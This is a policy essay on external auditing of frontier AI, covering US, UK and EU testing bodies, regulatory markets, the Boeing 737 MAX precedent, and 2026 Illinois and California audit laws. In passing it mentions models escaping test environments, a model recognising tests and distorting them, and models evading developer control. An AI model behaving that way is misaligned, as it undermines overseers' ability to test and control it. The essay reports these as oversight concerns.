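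The centre has had trouble with leadership as well as money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a director hired and fired within days in April and a successor who resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since.

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the money. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it had priority access to the government's supercomputers. It advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had more than 125 employees in 2025, but that number included lawyers, economists and administrators. It also put out a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing dangerous abilities. EU countries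 had until August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce the rest of the AI Act, and many missed the deadline.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, or 700 times CAISSI's annual budget. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels costs $1 million or more, so CAISSI's whole budget would pay for ten at most.

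### What governments already test

Governments have the greatest advantage over private auditors when a test depends on secret information. A private auditor can't properly check whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers are classified. CAISI can call on people who know them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the centre's TRAINS taskforce, which brings together experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The centre's own budget therefore understates what the American government could bring to a test.

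On May 5, 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The companies decide whether to make any improvements after an evaluation.

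An executive order of June 2 went further and called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that this is not a licensing requirement. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed a draft with the companies on August 4 but had no plans to publish it.

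Yet the government had already acted much as a licensing authority would. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market, and it worked with the company on security before letting the models return. So at least one government has refused a leading developer, which some doubt a licensing authority would ever do. But it had no public criteria that the developer or anyone else could have checked beforehand.

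The secrecy has drawn objections from left and right. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework's standards and procedures. They accepted that parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and make regulatory capture easier. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage after the government had cleared its model. A buyer would want to know the same about a private certificate.

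A public examiner isn't necessarily independent either. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. Critics fear politicians could soften or suppress findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

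The centre now seems to be publishing some research, although the Associated Press also found that it had stopped. Recent notices on NIST's website include one about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. On November 24 the centre published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. But a hospital or an insurer would want to see the results of tests on the leading American models, and advice on how to test is no substitute for those.

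### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way round the shortage in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which developed a paper they had written in 2019. They argue that legislators and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn what the public wants into technical rules, and that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Their solution is for governments to make companies buy regulation from private regulators. For medical chatbots, with invented details, it might go like this:

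1. The government sets an outcome, such as no more than one seriously harmful answer in 100,000 conversations.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods are likely to achieve that outcome.
3. The law requires every maker of a medical chatbot to sign up with one of them and pay its fees. The maker chooses which one and can switch later.
4. Each regulator writes its own detailed rules and enforces them. One might require a pharmacist to approve every dose, while another might have software watch live conversations and cut off the bad ones.
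5. The government checks the results. If a regulator's clients keep exceeding the limit, the regulator loses its licence and the clients have to find another.

Unlike an auditor, a private regulator of this kind also decides what the rules are. The attraction is that officials need to know only whether a chatbot is safe, not how to make it safe. Private regulators that find a cheaper or better method will win customers, so they have a reason to invest in research.

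Fathom, an American non-profit, has promoted a version of this idea to state legislatures. A California bill it supported in 2025 called the private bodies multistakeholder regulatory organisations, and later bills call them independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government still sets goals and licenses private experts to work out the details. Hadfield and Clark would make signing up compulsory, whereas Fathom's model has mostly relied on offering some protection in court to developers that an IVO has verified.

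Companies most likely to lose a lawsuit benefit most from protection against one, so a voluntary scheme might attract worse-than-average applicants, as the TRUSTe privacy seal apparently did. Unless the independent verification organisation (IVO) was strict enough to reject them, they would gain that protection.

### Can the government measure the outcome?

Licensed private bodies can probably make up for regulators' lack of staff and expertise on common harms, but the work is expensive. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a chatbot gives fewer than one seriously harmful answer in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 independent conversations without such an answer. If a doctor needs two minutes to read each one, that is 10,000 hours, or about six doctors working for a year. A maker with millions of users could afford this and has plenty of conversations to sample. The government would still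 need to make sure that the sample had not been manipulated, since the maker holds the records.

Catastrophes are far harder. Suppose that private regulators A and B each have five frontier developers as clients. Each of A's clients has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of B's has a 0.1% chance, so A's clients are ten times as dangerous. The probability that ten years pass without a catastrophe is:

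A: 0.99^50 ≈ 61%

B: 0.999^50 ≈ 95%

After ten years without a catastrophe, the government would still know very little about which private regulator was better. To show that the risk was below 1% per developer per year, it would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for a regulator with five clients. If a catastrophe did happen, the government could withdraw the regulator's licence only after the harm was done.

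Supporters can reply that the government should instead measure warning signs, as aviation authorities do with near misses. For AI, these might be thefts of model weights, agents that escape from their test environments, or the hours an expert team needs to get round a model's safeguards. This seems the best available answer, and all of these are more frequent than disasters. But knowing which warning signs matter takes much of the expertise that regulators lack, which was the reason for delegating. Some of the measures are themselves tests, so a model that recognises tests could distort them. Companies can also under-report incidents, and a regulator that depends on their fees has little reason to look for unreported ones.

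### Would private regulators compete on quality or on leniency?

A company wants cheap, quick regulation that rarely leads to a refusal, and private regulators competing for its business may offer exactly that. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that a regulator will lose its licence, so the outcome depends on how credible that threat is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a private regulator could earn an extra $5 million a year by being lenient with its clients, and that losing its licence would cost it $40 million. Leniency is profitable if the chance of losing the licence in a given year is below 5/40, or 12.5%. If the government is so short of staff that the chance is only 5%, the expected loss is $2 million, less than the $5 million gain. Honest regulators would lose customers to the lenient one and might have to become lenient too.

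A government without enough inspectors can't count on competition among licensed private bodies to produce good regulation. It could increase the penalties for poor work, but the largest penalties are hard to use. If only three bodies are able to regulate frontier models, closing one would leave its clients without a regulator and give the other two more bargaining power.

A law can also accidentally remove the reward for quality. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an online essay about New York's law on frontier AI, objects that a developer would satisfy the law equally well by hiring rigorous evaluators or box-ticking consultants. Companies required to buy an audit will usually choose the cheapest one that meets the legal requirement.

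The proponents' strongest reply is that private verification would build expertise outside the developers. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most people who understand frontier safety work for the developers, but steady demand for verification would draw engineers and security researchers into independent firms. Insurers, which now have no trusted outside basis for pricing catastrophic risks, could then use the firms' findings. An insurer that has to pay for disasters wants accurate reports, and it could refuse to cover the clients of a lax regulator. This could work well for ordinary losses, such as a patient harmed by a wrong dose, but it would work less well for losses larger than any insurer could pay.

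Private firms can pay more than CAISSI, but it is less clear that they can find enough qualified people, because they would recruit from the same small pool. They might also hire away the government's own testers. The UK government lists quality, skills and access to information among the main challenges for the private AI assurance market. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would reduce that dependence.

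Another way to stop private regulators from competing to be lenient is to have only one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, so they can't choose a more lenient regulator.

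Having a single private body would remove the competition that was supposed to produce better methods. The body would also have a handful of very large members, and if membership were voluntary, any one of them could damage it by leaving. FINRA has thousands of member firms, and none of them can leave and stay in the same business.

### Can a short-staffed government judge the judges?

Delegation is said to save effort partly because it leaves officials with fewer organisations to watch. If 500 companies make medical chatbots and five private regulators supervise them, officials watch five organisations instead of 500. They can re-examine a sample of each regulator's cases, and a few badly handled ones would justify a closer look at that regulator. Frontier AI offers no such saving because there are perhaps half a dozen leading developers, so the government might have nearly as many private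 regulators to watch as companies.

Regulators also need expertise to tell a good examination from a bad one. New York City's department missed most of the problems that the state's auditors found in audits of hiring software, even though those audits involved little more than dividing one rate by another.

Lawyers in England and Wales already work under an arrangement somewhat like a regulatory market. A public body, the Legal Services Board, oversees the separate bodies that regulate solicitors, barristers and other lawyers, and some firms can choose between them. The Board held one of these bodies, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, to account only after the law firm Axiom Ince had collapsed with about £60 million of its clients' money missing. An independent review for the Board found in 2024 that the Authority had not acted adequately before the collapse.

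### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

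This was lawful and normal. The FAA had long authorised manufacturers to carry out certification work, and at Boeing about 1,500 employees did so under the supervision of an FAA office with about 45 staff. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans (32%) to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

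Boeing first designed its MCAS software to move the plane's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. The inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA that detailed the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

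A committee of the US House of Representatives published its own investigation in September 2020. The committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

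In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The FAA had the legal power to stop the 737 MAX throughout, but it didn't know enough about MCAS to see a reason to use that power.

Unlike Boeing's staff, a licensed private regulator would not work for the manufacturer. It would probably face less undue pressure, though it would still face some if it feared losing a large client. The gap in officials' knowledge would be much the same, because in both arrangements they learn about the product mainly from the people they have delegated to and can miss changes made after the first assessment. AI systems also change far more often than airliners.

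Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that the same system certified planes for decades while flying became very safe. Ending delegation would also be expensive. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But AI regulators have far less to draw on than the FAA, which had decades of experience of how planes fail, mandatory reporting of incidents and investigators who examined every crash.

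A law Congress passed in December 2020 kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA may not delegate findings about an airliner's critical design features until its own staff have validated the assumptions about how people will behave. An equivalent rule for AI might let a private body test a medical chatbot's answers, but only after officials had checked for themselves whether patients notice warnings or pharmacists read what they approve. That would take a few good experts rather than 10,000.

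### What nine other industries do

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes to see when governments do the work themselves. The regimes, most of them American, cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each regime, the researchers asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

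They then ranked the regimes on several factors and compared the ranking with how much public bodies did. Governments were more involved where the possible harm to outsiders was great, the risks were poorly understood, the information was sensitive, and verifying companies' claims was costly. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

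Frontier AI resembles aviation on every one of these factors. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the work according to the kind of audit:

| Kind of audit | Who should do it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-critical tests of a model, especially with access to its internals | Public bodies, directly | Severe and uncertain risks; very sensitive information |
| Tests that only query the finished model | Private firms, under public oversight | Easier to carry out; needs less secret information |
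| Security and company governance | Private firms, under public oversight | Other industries have well-established methods |

Stein and colleagues add that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Obernolte's $100 million would be about enough, since it would pay for 400 people at $250,000 each if it all went on staff. CAISI's present budget is far too small. Stein and colleagues suggest covering the cost with a mix of public money and industry fees.

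The study describes what governments do and doesn't measure whether it works. Governments might run the audits in dangerous industries out of habit or because voters expect it. The researchers call their staffing figures rough first estimates. The comparison can also mislead, because a government can keep the final decision and still have little to do with the evidence behind it. Aviation ranks among the regimes with the most public involvement, yet the FAA left most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

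Even so, the division of labour makes sense because it assigns scarce officials to the work private firms are least able to do. Only governments hold the classified knowledge needed for some tests of dangerous abilities, and developers may be more willing to show their models' internals to a state laboratory than to a firm that also works for their rivals. Licensed private bodies are much better suited to overseeing medical chatbots that can't help anyone build a weapon, because there are many such chatbots, they fail often enough for the failures to be tallied, and a mistake by one private regulator would do limited damage before somebody noticed.

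The policy might be different in Europe, where the AI Office has legal duties concerning general-purpose models but only a small staff. A think tank called interface wants the Office to accredit and oversee a network of independent assessors, with grants and competitions to help the market grow. Accreditation would let the Office check assessors' competence before they did any harm, which is cheaper than discovering their incompetence through bad reports.

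### What a private scheme would have to get right

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, supports outside assessment in principle but has become wary of how legislators design it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly built system could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites New York's narrow hiring law as an example.

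These warnings imply that the outcomes a government measures in a regulatory market must include harms that are hard to count. If it measured only wrong doses, a private regulator could score well while its clients' chatbots talked patients out of seeing a doctor, a harm that might take years to show up in statistics. The people who bear the harms also need some say in choosing the outcomes, because the companies and the regulators they pay have little reason to add more.

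An earlier report, CDT (2025), more specifically recommends that whoever designs an assessment first define its goal, then decide how independent the assessor must be to meet it. A company that wants to find bugs can use a consultant it trusts, but a report meant to reassure the public needs a more independent assessor. Narrow, specific assessments are good at prompting action, but CDT warns against letting them crowd out broader inquiry. It also says assessors should disclose their methods, assumptions and the version of the system they examined. These disclosures would help a short-staffed government, since academics, journalists and rival firms could then find some of the errors its own inspectors missed.

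CDT's warning about protecting companies applies most directly to IVO schemes that offer developers a defence in court. Lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can force a company to hand over internal records. If a private regulator's approval makes such suits harder to win, the government loses a source of information about which regulators are failing, and the loss would matter most where the government has the fewest inspectors.

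## What do the American laws and pledges of 2026 require of auditors?

Of the American measures on outside AI auditors in 2026, only an Illinois law requires developers to undergo an audit. It will require the largest developers to be audited every year, starting in 2028. California will vet and register auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, Virginia has ordered a study, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by December 31, 2026. None of these measures has a track record yet, so the best guides to how they will work are their wording and the experience with compulsory audits in New York City and Europe.

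### Which developers Illinois will audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House then passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, although it targets companies like them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state requires an audit, according to the law firm Cooley's guide to the Act, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

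The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to be audited if it has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If 100,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about a month to reach 10^26.

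The Act probably wouldn't cover a company that built a medical chatbot on another company's model. An audit of the other company would do little to protect patients, because the Act is about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave wrong drug doses to 10,000 patients one at a time would not meet this definition.

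The threshold applies to each model as well as to the company. If a developer trained an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the safety plan that the auditor checks would not cover it, even if the plan covered the developer's other models.

### What the auditor will check

From January 1, 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides a model is dangerous, what it does about such a model, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied".

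The Act's text limits the audit to section 10, although Cooley describes it as an audit of compliance with the whole Act, as do Levi and colleagues. Section 10 covers the framework, the reports that developers publish when they release a model, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a developer that had illegally failed to report an incident, provided the developer had complied with section 10.

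Because developers write their own frameworks, a vague framework can also make an audit easier to pass. Suppose developer A promises that experts will spend 200 hours trying to get each new model to help with a biological weapon, but stops after 140 hours to meet a launch date. Its auditor finds the shortfall in the test logs, treats it as a material deviation and describes it in the report, as the Act requires. The attorney general could then sue A for breaking its own framework. Developer B promises only "appropriate expert testing" and spends 20 hours on it, and its auditor finds substantial compliance.

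So A gets the worse report after doing seven times as much testing. A could avoid this next year by copying B's wording, although it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. ISO/IEC 42001 has much the same weakness. Anyone comparing two developers will need to read their frameworks alongside the audits.

### Who may audit, and what they can see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the result. Nobody has to approve the choice, and no official can disqualify an auditor.

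The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. The Act does not specify whether the auditor may run its own tests on the models. For security, the developer may make the auditor work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable when the documents describe how to get round a safeguard against weapons, but an auditor without notes or copies may struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes, and a second auditor would find it hard to recheck the work.

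Besides giving a verdict, the audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and the kinds of information they examined. The lead auditor must sign it. A reader could at least tell whether the auditor spent months examining test logs or only briefly read the compliance manual.

### What the public and the state will see

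The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. This is a clear improvement on New York City's hiring law. In Illinois, a missing audit will be obvious because the state will also publish a list of registered large developers.

However, the developer does the redacting and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. Developer A might black out the figures 200 and 140 on the grounds that they would help an attacker. Readers would learn that A had departed from its testing plan, but not by how much.

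The Act gives state officials access to the report on request, subject to the same permitted redactions as the public copy. It also exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently thought that officials might obtain one. But a developer could argue that it may withhold a passage from the attorney general, who decides whether to sue and may know little more than the public does.

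Cooley, which advises companies, warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows that developers will have a financial reason to prefer bland reports. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins, which could lead a developer to fix real problems early but could also show it which auditors are easiest to satisfy.

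### Penalties and fees

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, publish the report or follow the framework. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it saved. If each missed audit counted as one violation, skipping three years in a row would cost up to $7 million. Leading developers can easily afford that, and will probably worry more about the publicity. A developer has to publish the auditor's recommendations, apart from any redactions, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

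All these penalties apply to developers. The Act sets none for an auditor who does careless work, although a client or a professional body might take action.

The Act provides money for enforcement. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying its share of what the state spends on administering the Act. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is in charge, must review reports of critical safety incidents. It has no equivalent duty to review the audits, so it could leave them unread even if it had plenty of money.

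### Does Illinois require audits that nobody can do?

The day before the House vote, the technology trade association NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that the audit requirement was impossible to meet. It argued that nobody had established standards or methods for auditing the safety of frontier models, or a way to certify the auditors, so developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk a penalty. NetChoice wanted the state to commission a study first, and to start the requirement only when the standards and auditors existed.

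Some of NetChoice's other complaints do not apply to the Act as passed. For example, it attacked a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the final text contains no such ban. Auditors therefore don't have to decide how much risk is reasonable. This makes their task much more feasible, but it also means a developer could pass an audit while taking risks that most people would reject.

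Supporters of the audits have described the same gap. In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a Chicago Tribune column carried by The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski write that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist", with no licence, registry or board that can discipline bad auditors. The two run AIQA Global, a company that sells AI assurance. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a set of rules, but have not yet combined this with expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and don't audit compliance.

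The Malackowskis add that many laboratories have research relationships with developers, and that the Act forbids this. That slightly overstates the ban, which is on having a financial interest. A paid research contract might count as one, but an unpaid collaboration probably wouldn't. A broad reading would make auditors more independent but could exclude many of the best-qualified people.

The usual reply to NetChoice is that the requirement will create the profession. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise. The Malackowskis do not consider the gap a flaw in the law, and they compare AI with grain, electricity and company shares. The Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load of grain. Later, in 1894, Underwriters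 Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago because manufacturers' own assurances weren't evidence. After the crash of 1929, Congress created rules for auditors of public companies.

This history only partly supports Illinois. In the Malackowskis' own account, somebody first works out how to measure a new technology, then a profession grows up around the measurement, and only then does the market trust it. Illinois has ordered the audits before anyone has agreed on the measurements. But the wait NetChoice proposes could be very long, because few firms will invest in a service that no one has to buy.

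"Impossible" is too strong, because accountants could work to a general standard such as ISAE 3000, and Brundage and colleagues consider their lowest level of AI audit already feasible. Developers will find firms willing to sign reports. More likely, each auditor will use different criteria or adopt the client's, as EY did when it used Meta's definition of "frequently". NetChoice's criticism would then be right about the quality of the audits, even if every developer had one on time.

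### California's designated auditors

By contrast, California's two laws deal with who may call themselves a qualified auditor but don't require any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026. The journalist Ramos reported that Newsom's office described them as the nation's first standards for independent third-party audits of AI. The state has yet to write most of those standards.

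The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of AI systems, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. Applicants must also state which tests, measurements and methods they propose to use. The deadline applies to the criteria, so the first designations may come later.

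The agency must also create procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The grounds it must consider include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Illinois has no comparable procedures, so a developer there could rehire an auditor that had missed an obvious danger, whereas California could withdraw that auditor's designation.

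The agency does not specialise in AI and will need help judging applicants' methods, so the law requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technical difficulties, and rivals may stop each other from shaping the criteria to suit one company. But the companies will be helping to decide who may audit them, and they share an interest in lenient auditors.

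Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report doesn't have to include how many companies the IVO assessed or how many of them failed, so an IVO that had never failed a company could meet the requirement without disclosing that.

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to use an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency must also post a prominent notice that publishing its criteria isn't a state endorsement of any AI system. This scheme is much weaker than Hadfield and Clark's compulsory regulatory market. Companies may still use IVOs to impress customers, and a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system may consider an audit. Illinois could benefit too, because auditors could conveniently use a Californian designation to show their competence in Illinois.

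### California's register of auditors

The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". SB 813 uses this term for an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses it in the same way, a firm that only tests whether a medical chatbot gives good advice might not have to register.

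Registered auditors must give the agency information about themselves, pay a yearly fee and display their registration number in advertisements. They must give each client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

The summaries mention no test of competence for registration. A hospital might therefore take the registration number in an auditor's advertisements as a sign of quality, when it mainly shows that the auditor has submitted its details and paid. IVO designation should be a stronger sign of quality, but buyers will have to learn to tell the two apart.

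The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed the bill as it then stood. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative called it "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. The representative said a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". The final version partly addresses these concerns, since registration starts a year after the IVO criteria are due. But an auditor can apparently register without meeting those criteria, so the Chamber's main objection still applies. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called the bill "a good first step" and compared it with the need for audited accounts.

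The register could be expensive to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) puts the agency's estimate for an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 40 auditors registered and their fees covered everything, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small laboratory with six researchers might give up auditing. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

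### How the conflict-of-interest rules changed

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred an auditor from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while they take part in its audit. It also bars them from an audit if they have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence or objectivity.

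| Situation | Earlier drafts | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An auditor joins the company a month after the audit | Forbidden | Allowed, unless they discussed the job during the audit |
| An auditor left the company's staff eight months before the audit | Forbidden | Depends on whether the past job would impair independence |
| An auditor has a business relationship with the company | No specific ban in the summaries | Forbidden if it would impair independence |

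The final version covers more kinds of conflict, including financial and business ties, but it is much weaker on auditors who hope to work for the developers they audit. An auditor can apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, possibly at twice the salary. The auditor may have had that job in mind throughout the audit, but no investigator could prove it if the auditor never mentioned it.

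The old bans were also easier to enforce, because an official needed only to compare two dates, while the new test requires a judgment about each relationship. There is a reasonable argument for the change. Very few people understand frontier models, and most of them work for developers. A strict 12-month ban would keep some of the best candidates out of auditing and discourage others who wanted to be free to join a developer later. A shorter ban on joining a client after an audit might have been a better compromise.

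Licensed accountants and their firms are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, presumably because their profession already has such rules. When the agency believes that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. The board is used to disciplining auditors, but its staff may know little about AI.

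### Virginia and Congress

Virginia has not set any rules for AI auditors yet. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that HB 797 requires a joint legislative commission to study the subject and recommend a law for licensing IVOs under an existing or new state agency. The group, which advised legislators on audit measures, expects a bill in early 2027.

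Section 112 of the Great American AI Act, a congressional draft from June 2026, proposes federal licensing of IVOs. A single federal licence could spare auditors from satisfying Californian, Virginian and other rules separately. It could also give developers and their customers one list of qualified auditors.

A federal law can either override state rules, which Congress has already tried to do for AI, or leave them in place and let states recognise federal rules as equivalent. The Illinois Act provides for the second possibility. A developer that follows a federal rule designated by the state counts as complying with the Act, to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. But the state may designate only rules that require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own, along with comparable incident reporting. A federal licence for auditors would not be enough by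 itself, because it would not require developers to be audited.

Any federal law looked unlikely this autumn. On September 30, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the House AI task force's recommendations obsolete.

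### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The accord says companies should make sure their models do not hack into systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

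Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. The company has controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

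This structure is sensible, partly because an auditor who finds a serious problem can take it to directors who don't run the company, even if the chief executive would rather ignore it. The accord also covers risks during training, when a dangerous model may already be able to cause harm.

But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

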